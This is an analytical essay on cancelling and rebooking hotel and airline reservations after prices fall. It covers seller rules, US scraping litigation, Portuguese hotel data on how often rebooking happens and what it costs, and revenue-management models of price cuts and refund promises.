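People who object to free cancellation are often objecting to speculative or duplicate bookings rather than to rebooking. A speculative booking holds a room or seat for a traveller who has no settled plan to use it. Duplicate bookings are two or more live reservations for the same traveller when only one can be used. Three tests separate these from rebooking: whether the traveller has a settled plan to travel, how many rooms or seats they hold at once, and how long they hold them.

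| Case | Settled plan? | Held at once | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The couple books the €125 room, then cancels the €140 one | Yes | Two rooms | Two minutes | Rebooking |
| The couple forgets to cancel the €140 room | Yes | Two rooms | Until they notice | Duplicate booking |
| A traveller reserves a room before deciding whether to go | No | One room | Up to the deadline | Speculative booking |
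| A traveller reserves three hotels for one weekend | Only for the weekend | Three rooms | Eight weeks | Duplicate booking |

The literal definition of a duplicate booking also covers the couple's two-minute overlap, but the overlap does almost no harm. The hotel in the earlier example expected 30 more bookings in the 36 days before the stay. If those are spread evenly, the chance that one arrives during the overlap is about 1 in 860. Even then, the hotel loses a sale only if the couple is holding its last room.

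The traveller who books three hotels can cost sellers far more than the couple who rebook at a lower rate. Suppose each hotel charges €140 a night for two nights, would otherwise have sold the room, and has an even chance of reselling it after a late cancellation. Each of the two unused hotels loses €140 on average, or €280 in total. A couple who rebooked a two-night stay at €125 a night instead of €140 would cost their hotel €30. If the traveller isn't sure about going away at all, the three reservations are also speculative, and all three hotels may end up with an empty room.

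Hotel terms don't clearly forbid holding rooms at three hotels at once. Marriott bans false bookings, but a traveller who might really use any of the three rooms hasn't clearly made one. Each hotel may also see only its own reservation, which looks like any other. Guests can therefore often hold all three rooms for two months without penalty, which costs hotels much more than replacing one booking with a cheaper one.

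Airlines set stricter limits for agencies. Delta lets an undecided passenger hold one reservation until the fare's ticketing deadline, which may be 24 hours, but not several overlapping ones. It also bans bookings under invented names. Virgin Atlantic doesn't let agents hold seats for undecided customers, and it counts similar itineraries on its own flights and another airline's as duplicates.

These rules don't clearly allow a short overlap during a swap. Delta tells agents to cancel the first reservation before making the second, and cancels duplicates as soon as it finds them. For a nonstop round trip, the duplicate fee would be $20. In Delta's examples of two reservations for one passenger, the airline cancels the older one, so a rebooked passenger would keep the cheaper fare. Virgin Atlantic requires agents to keep the original and cancel the new one, so the passenger would return to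 the higher fare. Air India doesn't charge for a duplicate if the agent removes it in time.

An agency that rebooks flights should therefore usually cancel first.

### Website terms and court cases

No US court appears to have decided whether a customer may cancel a booking because the price has fallen. This isn't surprising, since changing its rate conditions costs a hotel much less than suing a guest over €15. The US Department of Transportation's 24-hour guidance doesn't settle the question either.

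The closest case involves SWMonkey.com, a website that told Southwest Airlines customers when to rebook. In 2017, Southwest let passengers change tickets without a fee, so they could exchange a ticket for a cheaper one if the fare fell. SWMonkey, launched by two founders, checked fares on Southwest's website every day and texted customers when theirs dropped. It charged $3, but only to customers who saved at least $10. About 40 people signed up.

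Southwest sent its first demand letter two days after the site got its first customer. Southwest's website terms banned automated tools for monitoring fares, as well as commercial use by anyone except authorised travel agencies. The founders switched off the fare tracking later that month but left up a page linking to a free tool that people could use to check fares themselves. Southwest also wanted that page removed, and sued in January 2018 for breach of contract, unauthorised computer access and trademark infringement, among other claims.

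In March 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to dismiss *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Roundpipe, LLC*. At that stage, the court had to assume that Southwest's account of the facts was true, and it found the claims plausible on that basis. It didn't decide whether the founders had broken the law or the website terms, and it didn't question the customers' right to exchange their tickets under Southwest's policy.

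The founders mainly argued that Southwest had offered in its letters not to sue if they stopped, and that they had accepted the offer by switching off the tracking. This argument was unusual, so the ruling is a weak guide to how a court would treat a price tracker that fought the contract claim directly. *Southwest Airlines Wins Injunction Barring Travel Site from Scraping*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, mentions a 2019 settlement between Southwest and a fare-alert service, almost certainly this one.

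The same commentary describes a stronger result for Southwest in September 2021, when the Texas court barred the travel site Kiwi.com from scraping (automatically collecting data from) the airline's website. The court found that Southwest was likely to win its breach of contract claim, and rejected Kiwi's argument that it had never agreed to the website terms. Collecting fares from an airline's website without permission therefore carries a real legal risk for a price tracker in the United States, even if every customer it alerts is free to rebook.

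Hotel price trackers face similar terms. Marriott bans the use of robots and other automatic devices to monitor its sites without written permission. It also bans monitoring them by "manual processes", which, read literally, might cover a guest who checks a room's price every morning. Marriott surely doesn't intend to ban that, and it would have trouble telling such a guest from other shoppers.

A service that books on an airline's website as if it were the passenger may still face these problems. Virgin Atlantic, for example, requires anyone who books commercially for someone else to use its approved agency channels, where the churning rule applies. A service that only sends alerts and leaves the passenger to cancel and rebook avoids that rule, but it still needs a lawful source of fare data.

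## How often bookings are rebooked and what it costs sellers

In the first large study of rebooking, guests or their agents rebooked just under 1% of hotel reservations, and hotels lost about 0.17% of booked revenue as a result. Prices seem to fall after booking much more often than that, so most people who could save money by rebooking probably don't. For flights, the best available figures come from companies that sell price tracking.

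### The Portuguese hotel records

Kmiecik and Antonio started with 2,223,024 reservation records from 628 Portuguese properties, covering 2022 to 2024. All the records came from one brand of property management system, the software a hotel uses to record its bookings. After removing duplicates, stays of more than 30 nights, implausibly large parties and reservations without a positive room price, they had 1,973,137 reservations left. Customers had cancelled 245,331 of these, or 12.43%.

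The records don't include reasons for cancelling, so the researchers inferred rebookings from timing. They counted one whenever a cancellation and a new reservation at the same property came within a minute of each other, in either order, with the same arrival date and number of guests, and the new reservation had a lower nightly price. In their example, a guest cancels a €140 room at 12:00:30 and a €125 reservation appears at 12:01:05.

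Under this rule, 18,519 bookings counted as rebookings, which is 0.94% of reservations and 7.55% of cancellations. The rebooking rate rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 0.79% in 2023 and 1.09% in 2024. Kmiecik and Antonio suggest that travellers' growing use of online platforms explains the rise, but they don't test this. The records end in 2024, so the rate could well be higher now.

The cancelled bookings were worth €7.66 million and their replacements €6.42 million, so rebooking displaced €1.24 million in revenue. That averages €67.03 per reservation, or €22.63 a night, which is 17.1% of the original nightly price.

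The €1.24 million loss was 0.17% of the value of all reservations, or 63 cents per reservation. The study doesn't report this percentage, which is calculated here from its average reservation value of €367.93 and its total of 1,973,137 reservations, together worth about €726 million. Hotels never collected that full amount because customers cancelled some bookings. If the cancelled bookings were of average value, the loss was about 0.2% of the value of the rest.

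### Which hotels lost the most

About 200 of the 628 properties had no rebookings. The other 426 lost an average of €2,914 each over the three years, or about €970 a year. Four lost more than €30,000. A hotel in the Azores had the highest rebooking rate, 4.17%, and apparently also the largest loss, more than €60,000. The hotel with the most rebookings, 873, lost less because its guests had shorter stays and cheaper rooms.

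Guests rebooked 1.13% of reservations in the Lisbon area and 0.62% in the Algarve. Kmiecik and Antonio report a rate of 1.14% for Porto, but their counts (1,926 rebookings out of 137,862 reservations) give 1.40%, more than twice the Algarve's rate. They suggest that Porto may attract more business and short-stay visitors, who are better able to watch prices.

The table shows some of the property types. The last column is the rebooking rate multiplied by the nightly loss, which gives the cost of rebooking averaged over all reservations.

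| Property type | Rebooking rate | Loss per night when rebooked | Loss per night over all reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday resort | 1.14% | €32.08 | €0.37 |
| Hotel | 1.02% | €22.04 | €0.22 |
| Guest accommodation | 0.78% | €25.09 | €0.20 |
| Rural hotel | 0.57% | €43.15 | €0.25 |
| Tourist apartments | 0.44% | €20.99 | €0.09 |
| Inn | 0.09% | €39.00 | €0.04 |

Kmiecik and Antonio see a pattern of larger losses per rebooking in places with fewer rebookings. Rural hotels and inns fit this pattern, but holiday resorts have both the highest rebooking rate and a large loss, and campsites have a low rate (0.23%) and the smallest loss (€14.91). The pattern is also uncertain across regions. The areas with the highest nightly losses, such as Baixo Alentejo and Douro, had so few rebookings that a handful of large price cuts could have produced those losses.

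The paper's average loss per stay outside hotels, €75.02, also looks wrong. Its totals for hotels and for other properties imply a figure closer to €110.

### Who rebooks and when

Two-person parties made 70% of the rebookings, solo travellers 21% and families 6%, although families made 9% of all reservations. When families rebooked, they saved €6.22 a night more than other guests. North American and Asian guests also saved more than average. The researchers suggest that these guests may be better at exploiting price changes, but they may just book more expensive rooms, where the same percentage cut saves more euros.

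Nearly half of the rebookings came within a week of the original booking, and about 80% within a month. The average replacement was made 52 days before arrival, so last-minute discounts can't explain most of the rebookings. Some guests probably found the same room cheaper on another site a few days after booking, even though the hotel hadn't cut its price.

The bookings that guests replaced averaged €132.18 a night, compared with €117.45 for all reservations, and a third of them were in the top quarter of prices at their own hotel. The replacements averaged €109.55, so hotels lost €22.63 a night compared with the original bookings. About €15 of that loss came from guests giving up an above-average price, and about €8 from their paying less than the average guest. Guests who rebooked therefore usually ended up with a fairly ordinary price.

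### What the one-minute rule misses

Kmiecik and Antonio acknowledge that the one-minute window fits automated systems best, and they call their count a conservative lower bound. The couple in the earlier example held two rooms for two minutes while they switched, so the study would have missed their rebooking. A longer window would have caught more manual rebookings but also more false matches.

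Even a large undercount would leave the total loss fairly small. If the rule caught only one rebooking in three, and the ones it missed saved guests the same amount on average, the loss would be about 0.5% of booked value. If every cancellation in the records had been a rebooking with the average saving, the loss would be 2.3%, which is far above any plausible figure because many people cancel when they no longer want to travel.

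The rule also misses price cuts that a hotel makes to an existing reservation, because the researchers kept only the latest version of each reservation. If a guest phoned to complain and the receptionist cut the price from €140 to €125, the hotel lost €15 but the study recorded no rebooking.

Other errors inflate the count of rebookings. Because the data had no field for room type, breakfast or cancellation terms, a guest who gave up a sea view to save money would count as rebooking, and so would one who moved from the €140 refundable rate to the €120 prepaid rate. Some matches may also be ordinary edits, since a booking site's software may send the hotel a cancellation and a new booking seconds apart when a customer changes a reservation.

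Price trackers probably didn't make most of the Portuguese rebookings, because guests rebooked only 695 reservations more than once, less than 4% of the number of rebookings. At Brown University, where software checks prices every day, the average eligible hotel booking gets rebooked 1.2 times. If similar software had made most of the rebookings in Portugal, there should have been more repeats.

Coincidental matches are a smaller problem, even though the records had no customer identities to confirm that the same person made both bookings. The average property took about three reservations a day, so the chance of an unrelated one arriving within a minute of a given cancellation was about 0.4%. To be mistaken for a rebooking, it would also have needed the same arrival date, the same party size and a lower price.

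The true rebooking rate is probably above 0.94%, because most people who rebook by hand need more than a minute. But without data on room types, it is hard to be sure that 0.94% is a lower bound.

### What the €1.24 million leaves out

Kmiecik and Antonio call their figure gross displacement because they couldn't see cancellation fees, which would reduce the hotels' losses. Fees probably don't change the total much, because few guests would pay €100 to save €67, and most of these rebookings happened long before a typical cancellation deadline. The figure also leaves out the staff time hotels spend on extra bookings and cancellations, and any errors these cause in demand forecasts.

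Commission could affect the hotel's loss more. Suppose a guest cancels an average €413.76 booking on a site that charges the hotel 15%, and rebooks on the hotel's own website for €346.74. The hotel would have received €351.70 from the first booking, so it loses only about €5. If the guest instead moves from the hotel's website to the booking site, the hotel receives €294.73 instead of €413.76 and loses about €119. The records included the sales channel, but the study doesn't report how many rebookings went in each direction.

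The study doesn't count guests who cancelled and switched to another hotel. If the room then stays empty, one such guest costs the original hotel as much as six who rebook. The records contain about 12 other cancellations for every rebooking, so even if only a small share of those guests switched to a cheaper hotel, hotels could have lost more from switching than from rebooking.

A lower price may also have brought in new guests, and the researchers couldn't separate this effect from existing guests rebooking. The €1.24 million is therefore the discount that existing customers took, and hotels may have earned some or all of it back from new bookings.

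### How often hotel prices fall after booking

Kmiecik and Antonio found no earlier estimate of what rebooking costs hotels, and they call the research on airlines and cruises dated. Most other hotel figures come from companies that sell price tracking. These figures usually count how often the company found a lower price, not how often travelers rebooked.

According to Piccoli and Pigni, TRIPBAM estimated that a lower rate appears for business travel 5% of the time for the identical room type, with average savings of $60 a stay, and 15% of the time for other room types at the same hotel, with average savings of $80. BCD Travel (2017), a corporate travel agency, also reported finding a lower rate about 15% of the time. Its tracking service ran on TRIPBAM's technology, so the two estimates aren't independent.

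Consumer figures can be much higher. RatePunk's *Ever tracked hotel price AFTER booking?* reports that prices fell for 57% of the 28,000 bookings the company's browser extension tracked over 12 months, with an average saving of $62. People who install such an extension probably choose bookings that are more likely to get cheaper. Loose matching may also have raised the percentage.

| Source | What it compared | How often it found a lower price | Average saving |
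|---|---|---|---|
| Piccoli and Pigni | Same hotel and room type | 5% | $60 a stay |
| Piccoli and Pigni | Same hotel, different room type | 15% | $80 a stay |
| BCD Travel | Rates after booking | About 15% | Not given |
| RatePunk | Prices after booking | 57% | $62 a booking |

Comparing these figures with the Portuguese rebooking rate gives a very rough estimate of the claim rate. Guests rebooked 0.94% of bookings, so they took about one opportunity in five if prices fell for 5% of bookings, and fewer than one in 50 if prices fell for 57%. The estimate is rough because the figures mix different countries and types of traveller, and some of the Portuguese guests couldn't cancel for free.

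Companies that track all their bookings take advantage of a larger share of price drops. TRIPBAM's corporate clients took about half of the savings it found. BCD Travel (2016) reported that the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch rebooked more than 70% of the time and saved over $60 a night when it found a lower rate. However, a travel agency is likely to pick a successful client for a press release.

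### What corporate programs save

TRIPBAM's estimates also allow a rough check on the Portuguese loss. A 5% chance of saving $60 is worth $3 per booking, or $1.50 if clients take half of the savings. Piccoli and Pigni report that by 2016 the company was monitoring about 170,000 bookings a month, and that monitored bookings were worth $81 million. If that figure is also monthly, the average booking was worth $476, which is plausible for a business trip. The $1.50 saving would then be about 0.3% of booked value, compared with 0.17% in Portugal.

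BCD Travel put its clients' net savings at $110,000 for every 50,000 hotel bookings, or $2.20 per booking. This is also small, even though the service tracked prices for everyone in the program, and it is hard to reconcile with the Abercrombie & Fitch example. If BCD found a lower rate for 15% of bookings, clients saved an average of less than $15 net for each lower rate. Most clients may have claimed fewer price drops than Abercrombie & Fitch, or found smaller ones, and fees may have taken part of the savings.

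Some of TRIPBAM's early figures also look like estimates rather than measurements. In January 2015, the company reported monitoring 20,000 reservations, finding $249,000 of savings and realising $136,950. In February, it reported monitoring 30,000 reservations, finding $373,500 and realising $205,425. Both months work out to exactly $12.45 of savings found per reservation and exactly 55% of those savings realised. Real bookings would be very unlikely to produce identical ratios two months in a row.

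Advertised savings can be much larger because they include more than rebooking, such as moving travellers to a different hotel. TRIPBAM's current owner, Emburse, claims that its hotel and flight tracking can save companies "up to 5-10%" of their annual travel spending. In *The Future of Corporate Travel Savings*, Reynolds (2025) gives an average hotel saving of $120 a stay and says the software finds a saving 35% of the time when it searches alternative hotels. That would average $42 a stay if travellers accepted every offer.

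Percentages that cover only successful rebookings can also be misleading. According to Stanford's *Egencia Savings Finder*, the university can save an average of 14% on flights and 7% on hotels, but only on bookings that the software changes. If it changed one hotel booking in 20, the average saving across all hotel bookings would be about 0.35%. For flights, the software acts only when the saving is more than $70, which is 14% of a $500 ticket. A lower threshold would lead to more rebookings but a smaller average saving.

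### How often airfares fall after booking

Junova has published the most detailed figures for flights. The Straits Times reports that the company monitored 10,000 flights between September 2025 and July 2026, and that about 22% had at least one fare drop after booking. Of those, about 40% had more than one. Yeni Alanya's *Uçak bileti fiyatı düşerse para iadesi mümkün mü?* adds, from the same research, that 2,236 bookings became cheaper and that one ticket had 13 drops.

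A fare drop doesn't always lead to a claim, and Junova sells the service that makes the claims. The company also says it recovered $550,476 in refunds and credits, averaging $155 per transaction, which implies about 3,550 transactions. That would be 1.6 transactions for each booking that became cheaper, which is consistent with many of those fares dropping more than once. The money therefore probably came from the same 10,000 bookings, though Yeni Alanya doesn't say so directly.

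If it did, the airlines gave back up to 2.8% of the value of those bookings, or more than $20 million in total. This is about 16 times the Portuguese hotel figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because everyone in Junova's sample used a price tracker, while the Portuguese records cover all guests, most of whom probably never checked the price again.

Junova's customers are also unusual. Their average booking was worth more than $2,000, so many must have been buying premium seats or tickets for several people. One booking recovered $11,854, about 2% of the total. Someone with a $300 domestic ticket should expect much less than $155 per claim.

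It is unclear how many ordinary passengers claim fare drops. JetBack says travellers "rarely" do, because the process is slow and hard to understand, but it gives no figure. The company told The Straits Times it had recovered $2.4 million since early 2025. At the $220 average per flight it advertised at launch, that is only about 11,000 flights.

These sums are tiny for the airlines. JetBack's total of $2.4 million over more than a year and a half is less than 0.1% of the $2.84 billion that US carriers collected in change and cancellation fees in 2019. The cost to airlines is even lower than $2.4 million, because some of that total is credit that passengers will never use.

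The US figures are also a poor guide to countries where cancelling is expensive. In Turkey, passengers who want a lower fare must cancel and buy again, and Yeni Alanya warns that the deductions on promotional tickets are usually larger than the drop in price.

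## How rebooking changes a seller's pricing decision

A hotel that cuts a price attracts some guests who wouldn't have come otherwise, but also gives a discount to others who would have paid more. Rebooking extends that discount to guests who have already booked. A manager who expects many of them to claim it has a reason to make fewer and smaller cuts.

### When a price cut pays

Suppose a hotel is thinking of cutting its refundable rate from p to q. It expects n1 new bookings if it cuts and n0 if it doesn't. It already holds B refundable bookings at the old price, and a share r of those guests (the claim rate) will rebook at the new one. The cut pays when:

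q·n1 − p·n0 > r·B·(p − q)

A hotel deciding whether to cut its rate has to weigh the extra revenue from new bookings against the revenue it would lose when guests with existing bookings rebook at the lower rate.

Suppose a hotel has sold 60 rooms at €140 and could sell 8 more at that price or 15 more at €120. New guests would bring in €1,120 at the higher price and €1,800 at the lower one, so the cut gains €680 before refunds. Each existing guest who rebooks costs the hotel €20. If one in five rebooks, refunds total €240 and the hotel is still €440 ahead. If half rebook, refunds total €600 and it is only €80 ahead. If more than about 57% rebook, the hotel earns less than it would have by keeping the price at €140.

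The number of existing bookings matters as much as the claim rate. The hotel in the earlier example, with 40 of its 100 rooms sold, expected an extra €800 from cutting its price to €125, and would give back only €600 even if all 40 guests rebooked. A hotel that expects heavy rebooking should make its cuts early, before it has many bookings to reprice, although it will know less about how well the date will sell.

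The manager can also choose a smaller cut. Suppose each euro off the price sells 0.35 more rooms on average, which matches the seven extra rooms for €20. The table shows the most profitable price for the hotel with 60 bookings.

| Claim rate | Gain from cutting to €120 | Most profitable price | Gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €680 | €81 | €1,201 |
| 20% | €440 | €99 | €601 |
| 40% | €200 | €116 | €206 |
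| 60% | −€40 | €133 | €18 |
| 100% | −€520 | €140 (no cut) | €0 |

As more guests rebook at the lower price, the most profitable price cut gets smaller. This happens well before the claim rate, the share of guests who rebook, reaches about 68%, at which point no cut is worthwhile. A manager who cut the price to €81 assuming that nobody would rebook would lose €215 if 40% of guests did.

### What the condition leaves out

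The condition treats the claim rate as fixed, but more guests will rebook to save €30 than to save €5. It also leaves out the cost of serving new guests. If cleaning and breakfast cost €20 a room, the seven extra guests cost €140, and the €20 cut becomes unprofitable at a claim rate of 45% instead of 57%. For airlines, refunds cost less than their face value when some travel credit goes unused.

Existing guests may also have paid different prices. *Phase Transitions in Learning and Earning under Price Protection Guarantee* (Feng, Zhu and Jasin, 2022) gives a more general version for a seller that refunds any price drop within a set period after purchase. It subtracts refunds to recent buyers from the revenue on new sales. Each buyer's refund is the amount, if any, by which the new price falls below the lowest price since their purchase. A guest who booked at €140 and already rebooked at €125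 would cost the hotel only another €5 if the price fell to €120.

In the model, a seller who knows how customers respond to prices should pick the best price and never change it, so it never owes a refund. This result assumes that demand is the same in every period and that the seller never runs out of stock, and neither is true of hotels or airlines.

Most of the paper concerns a seller that must find the best price by trying several. Refunds make these experiments more expensive, because trying a lower price also reduces what the seller earns from recent sales. Feng and colleagues show that a standard learning algorithm can keep switching between two prices and paying refunds, so its losses grow in proportion to its running time. With the best algorithm, the revenue lost while learning grows roughly as √T + min(M, T^(2/3)), where T is the number of pricing periods and M is the length of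 the refund period. For a room whose price can change daily for 300 days, the refund period would start to matter at about 17 days and stop adding to the loss at about 45. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but many refundable hotel bookings stay open longer than that.

A hotel can also avoid the refund bill by waiting to cut rates until existing guests can no longer cancel for free. In a survey by Bookassist, which sells booking technology to hotels, one hotelier in Spain reported cutting rates only at the last minute, outside the free-cancellation window. If the hotel in the example did this, B would be zero and refunds would not offset any extra revenue from new guests. However, fewer new guests would probably be available so late. Rebooking may therefore delay some price cuts until the last day or two before arrival rather than prevent them.

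### Why guests keep searching after they book

The claim rate depends partly on what guests expect the hotel to do. Schwartz (2021), in *Consumers vs. Revenue Managers*, describes four responses to a quoted room rate: book, book and keep searching, search without booking, or go elsewhere (which includes not booking at all). The choice depends on the quoted rate, the chance of a better deal later, the chance that the room will still be available, the effort of searching and the price of another hotel if this one sells out.

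Suppose a room costs €140, and a guest expects a 30% chance that the price will fall to €125 and a 10% chance that the hotel will sell out, leaving only a €190 room elsewhere. Otherwise the price stays the same. Booking and not searching further costs €140. Booking with free cancellation and continuing to search costs €135.50 on average, plus the effort of searching. Searching without booking costs €140.50 on average, plus the same effort, because the guest might end up in the €190 room. Booking and continuing to search is therefore the best option if the guest values the effort at less than €4.50. Price-tracking software reduces that effort to almost nothing.

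Schwartz argues that cancelling and rebooking damages the two things revenue managers rely on most, their forecasts and their control over prices. To forecast occupancy, a manager has to predict new bookings and subtract expected cancellations, and every extra prediction adds error. Cancellations also depend on the hotel's own prices, so the next price change will alter what the manager is trying to forecast.

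In the 60-booking example, a claim rate of 20% would produce 12 rebookings alongside the 15 new guests. A manager who looked only at new reservations would see 27 and conclude that the €20 cut had sold 19 extra rooms, when it had sold seven. A manager who looked only at the 12 cancellations might think demand was weakening and cut the price again. This part of the damage seems fixable, because matching cancellations to new bookings would avoid both mistakes.

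The harm to price discrimination is harder to undo. Hotels try to identify guests who will pay more and keep them from buying at the discounted rate. The couple who booked at €140 have shown they will pay €140. If they can rebook at €120 when the hotel discounts its empty rooms, the hotel can't charge them the higher price even though it identified them correctly.

Schwartz also suggests, partly from anecdotal evidence, that some guests enjoy outsmarting the hotel. Schwartz and Chen found earlier that common pricing policies can reduce revenue from such customers by encouraging them to keep trying. Other experiments by Schwartz and colleagues indicate that hotels can persuade more people to simply book by offering fewer last-minute discounts or stating that few rooms remain at the current price. Fewer discounts should work on everyone, though a scarcity message won't influence software that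 only compares rates.

### How airlines can allow for rebooking

In *The real theory and practice of revenue management*, Hopman (2020) describes how an airline's system calculates the lowest price it should accept for the next seat. If too many seats are empty as departure approaches, that minimum drops sharply and the airline puts cheaper booking classes back on sale, even though late bookers are often willing to pay the most.

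A system that assumes each passenger wants one particular fare will overvalue these cheap sales. Hopman simulated passengers who always bought the cheapest fare available. At medium demand, a system that accounted for this behavior earned 49% more than one that assumed passengers would stick to their intended fare. The gap is so large partly because every simulated passenger traded down, which real passengers can't always do.

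Gorin, Walczak and colleagues (2012) applied similar reasoning to rebooking in *Incorporating cancel and rebook behavior in revenue management optimization*. They assumed that passengers search continuously until departure for a lower fare on the same flights and dates, and rebook whenever one appears. They adapted an existing method that changes the value an airline's system assigns to each fare to account for customers who would have paid more. (Revenue managers call this "fare adjustment", which does not mean repricing a customer's ticket.) Their simulations showed benefits from accounting for rebooking.

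The hotel example illustrates such a correction. The cut to €120 sells seven extra rooms and gains €680, so each extra sale is worth about €97. If a fifth of existing guests rebook, the gain drops to €440 and each extra sale is worth about €63. A system that used €63 instead of €120 would be much slower to offer the lower price. But the assumption of constant searching implies a claim rate near one, and an airline that made that assumption today would probably withhold discounts that would still be profitable.

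Hopman also tests a simpler rule, under which the airline never reopens a cheap fare class once it has closed it. Passengers then gain nothing by waiting. In simulations, the rule raised revenue when more than about one passenger in eight would otherwise have delayed buying. Those passengers were delaying a first booking, not rebooking, but the rule would also remove most of the fare drops that rebookers look for.

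Some airlines once promised to refund the difference if the same fare became cheaper before departure. Hopman found evidence that at least one major Canadian airline still had such a rule in 2020.

### Does the refundable rate already pay for rebooking?

Masiero, Viglia and Nieto-Garcia (2020), in *Strategic consumer behavior in online hotel booking*, treat a refundable rate as both insurance against a change of plans and a chance to get a later discount. In their choice experiment, people found free cancellation more attractive when they expected a price drop, when the stay was further in the future and when the seller offered automatic rebooking. Risk-seeking people responded most to automatic rebooking. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that some customers knowingly pay for the chance to rebook.

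*Sticky price for declining risk* (Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia, 2024) measures how much customers pay for flexibility, using about 25 million room postings from roughly 3,500 hotels on Booking.com. The data cover France and the UK in 2017, and the US and Canada in 2019. Refundable rooms cost more than identical non-refundable ones by about 10% to 15% of the full price. On a €140 room that is €14 to €21, so the couple's €20 premium is typical.

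A €20 premium for a refundable rate has to cover ordinary cancellations as well as rebooking. Suppose one refundable guest in five cancels because of a change of plans, and the hotel fails to resell half of those rooms, losing €140 on each. Those losses average €14 per refundable booking, leaving €6 of the premium. If each rebooking costs the hotel €15, that would cover rebooking by up to 40% of refundable guests.

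Guests at the Portuguese hotels rebooked just under 1% of reservations, far below that level. If every guest whose price fell claimed the lower price, the cost would be €0.75 a booking if prices fell for 5% of bookings. It would be €8.55 if they fell for 57%, as RatePunk found among its users, and the premium would no longer cover it. At present, though, most hotels that charge a normal premium probably earn far more from it than they lose to rebooking.

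Hotels don't necessarily set the premium for refundable rates with rebooking in mind. *Dynamic Pricing for Airline Revenue Management Problem with Cancellation Possibility* (Selçuk, 2014), for example, bases the price of the right to a refund on the buyer's risk of having to cancel. A premium calculated only this way would charge for the insurance but not for the chance to rebook at a lower price.

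Lacetera and colleagues found that the premium for a refundable rate barely falls as check-in approaches, although a guest arriving in a week is much less likely to change plans than one arriving in three months. They tested whether hotels keep the premium high to recover the cost of rooms left empty by cancellations, and found no support for this. They favour the explanation that some travellers overestimate how likely they are to cancel, and hotels charge them more because of it. The right to rebook can't explain the flat premium either, since it also loses value closer to check-in, when the price has less time to fall. On this evidence, sellers may be right that they didn't set the premium to cover rebooking, even though it brings in enough to do so.

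Travelers can also avoid much of the premium for a refundable booking even if prices don't fall. In Hopman's example, an Emirates passenger books a return trip from Dubai to Sydney four months ahead. A non-refundable fare costs $762, one with a $110 cancellation fee costs $1,318, and one with free cancellation costs $2,010. The passenger buys the $1,318 fare, then cancels it a week before departure, when the plans are firm, and buys the $762 fare. After the $110 fee, this saves $446 (Hopman gives $456, a subtraction error).

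The couple could do the same by swapping their €140 refundable room for the €120 prepaid one just before the cancellation deadline. They would then have had the right to cancel for six weeks without paying the €20 premium for it. This isn't strictly rebooking, because neither price has fallen, but it may threaten the refundable premium more. A guest who rebooks has to wait for a price drop, whereas the cheaper prepaid rate is often available from the start. The main risk is that the prepaid rate will have risen or sold out by the time the guest wants it.

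Two Cornell researchers, Carvell and Quan, proposed that hotels charge separately for a guarantee that the guest will pay the lowest rate offered before arrival. They used a formula from financial markets to price it. Hospitality Net's *Cornell Research Report Proposes "Exotic Option" for Hotel Reservations* reports their argument that hotels give guests a free option on a room and that existing low-price guarantees are too limited to stop guests from searching and switching. According to 4Hoteliers, the price of the guarantee would fall as arrival approached, and guests who bought it would have no reason to keep searching. The hotel would still bear the cost of price drops, but it would have charged for them in advance.

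### Why a seller might promise to refund price cuts

Research on sellers who choose to promise early buyers a refund if the price later falls suggests that these refunds can sometimes raise the seller's profit. Customers wait if they know that a seller will discount unsold stock later. The seller would do better if it could convince them that it won't cut the price, but once the early customers have paid, it will be tempted to cut it. The promised refunds make a later cut expensive, so customers can believe that it won't happen.

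Suppose 20 guests would pay up to €140 for a room, another six would pay up to €100, and the hotel has space for all of them. If the first 20 expect a price cut, they wait and everyone pays €100, which brings in €2,600. If the hotel promises refunds, however, cutting the price to €100 after 20 guests have booked at €140 would bring in €600 from the other six but cost €800 in refunds. The hotel doesn't cut the price, so the 20 guests have no reason to wait, and the hotel earns €2,800 with six rooms left empty.

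*Durable-Good Monopoly and Best-Price Provisions* (Butz, 1990) shows that a monopolist selling a long-lasting product can use certain best-price promises to earn as much as it would by renting the product out or committing to sell a fixed quantity, but that these promises are practical only in special circumstances.

*Most-Favored-Customer Protection versus Price Discrimination over Time* (Png, 1991) models a market closer to travel, because the seller's unsold capacity is worthless. Promising refunds lets the seller charge more in advance but sometimes leaves capacity empty, as in the example. Png favours promising refunds when capacity is large. He leans towards a high price followed by discounts when customers are less sure how many others want to buy, probably because customers who fear missing out already have a reason to buy early. A large resort in low season would therefore gain more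 from promising refunds than a small hotel that might sell out.

To raise revenue, the promise also has to change what customers do. If the 20 guests in the example would have booked at €140 anyway, without thinking about later prices, the hotel could have cut to €100 afterwards and earned €3,400. Promising refunds would then cost it €600. Lai, Debo and Sycara (2010) reach the same conclusion for retailers in *Buy Now and Match Later*. A refund promise can substantially raise profit when enough customers are prepared to wait, but can reduce it when only a few are.

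Their model also suggests a problem with applying the theory to hotels, because the promise can hurt the seller if the product loses very little value for customers who wait. A winter coat is worth less in February than in November, but a room for 15 June is worth the same to a guest whether they book it in May or June. The risk that the hotel sells out may act like a loss in value, but that risk is small in a half-empty hotel.

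Lai and colleagues also found that the share of customers who claim refunds makes little difference to how well the promise works. This is consistent with the price-cut condition, in which the claim rate decides whether a cut pays, because a seller that expects many claims can choose not to cut. In the example with 60 bookings, the hotel's loss from rebooking grows with the claim rate until it reaches €680, the whole gain from the €20 cut. Beyond that point the hotel keeps its price at €140, so a higher claim rate adds nothing to the loss.

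### When rebooking would steady prices

*Online Low-Price Guarantees* (Marcus and Anderson, 2006) points out that reservations customers can cancel without penalty resemble a low-price guarantee. If so, widespread rebooking could lead sellers to keep prices steadier and offer fewer late bargains. The seven guests who would have come at €120 but not at €140 would lose most. Guests who planned to rebook would also lose, because there would be no lower price to switch to. Lai and colleagues found that refund promises generally leave consumers worse off, although both sides can gain in some cases.

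Rebooking discourages price cuts only if the claim rate is high and sellers know it. Rough estimates for hotels range from one opportunity in five to fewer than one in 50. In the example, refunds would total €24 to €240, against a gain of €680, and few managers would give up the cut to avoid them. Corporate programs that claim half or more of their price drops could have more influence, but only at hotels where they make up much of the business.

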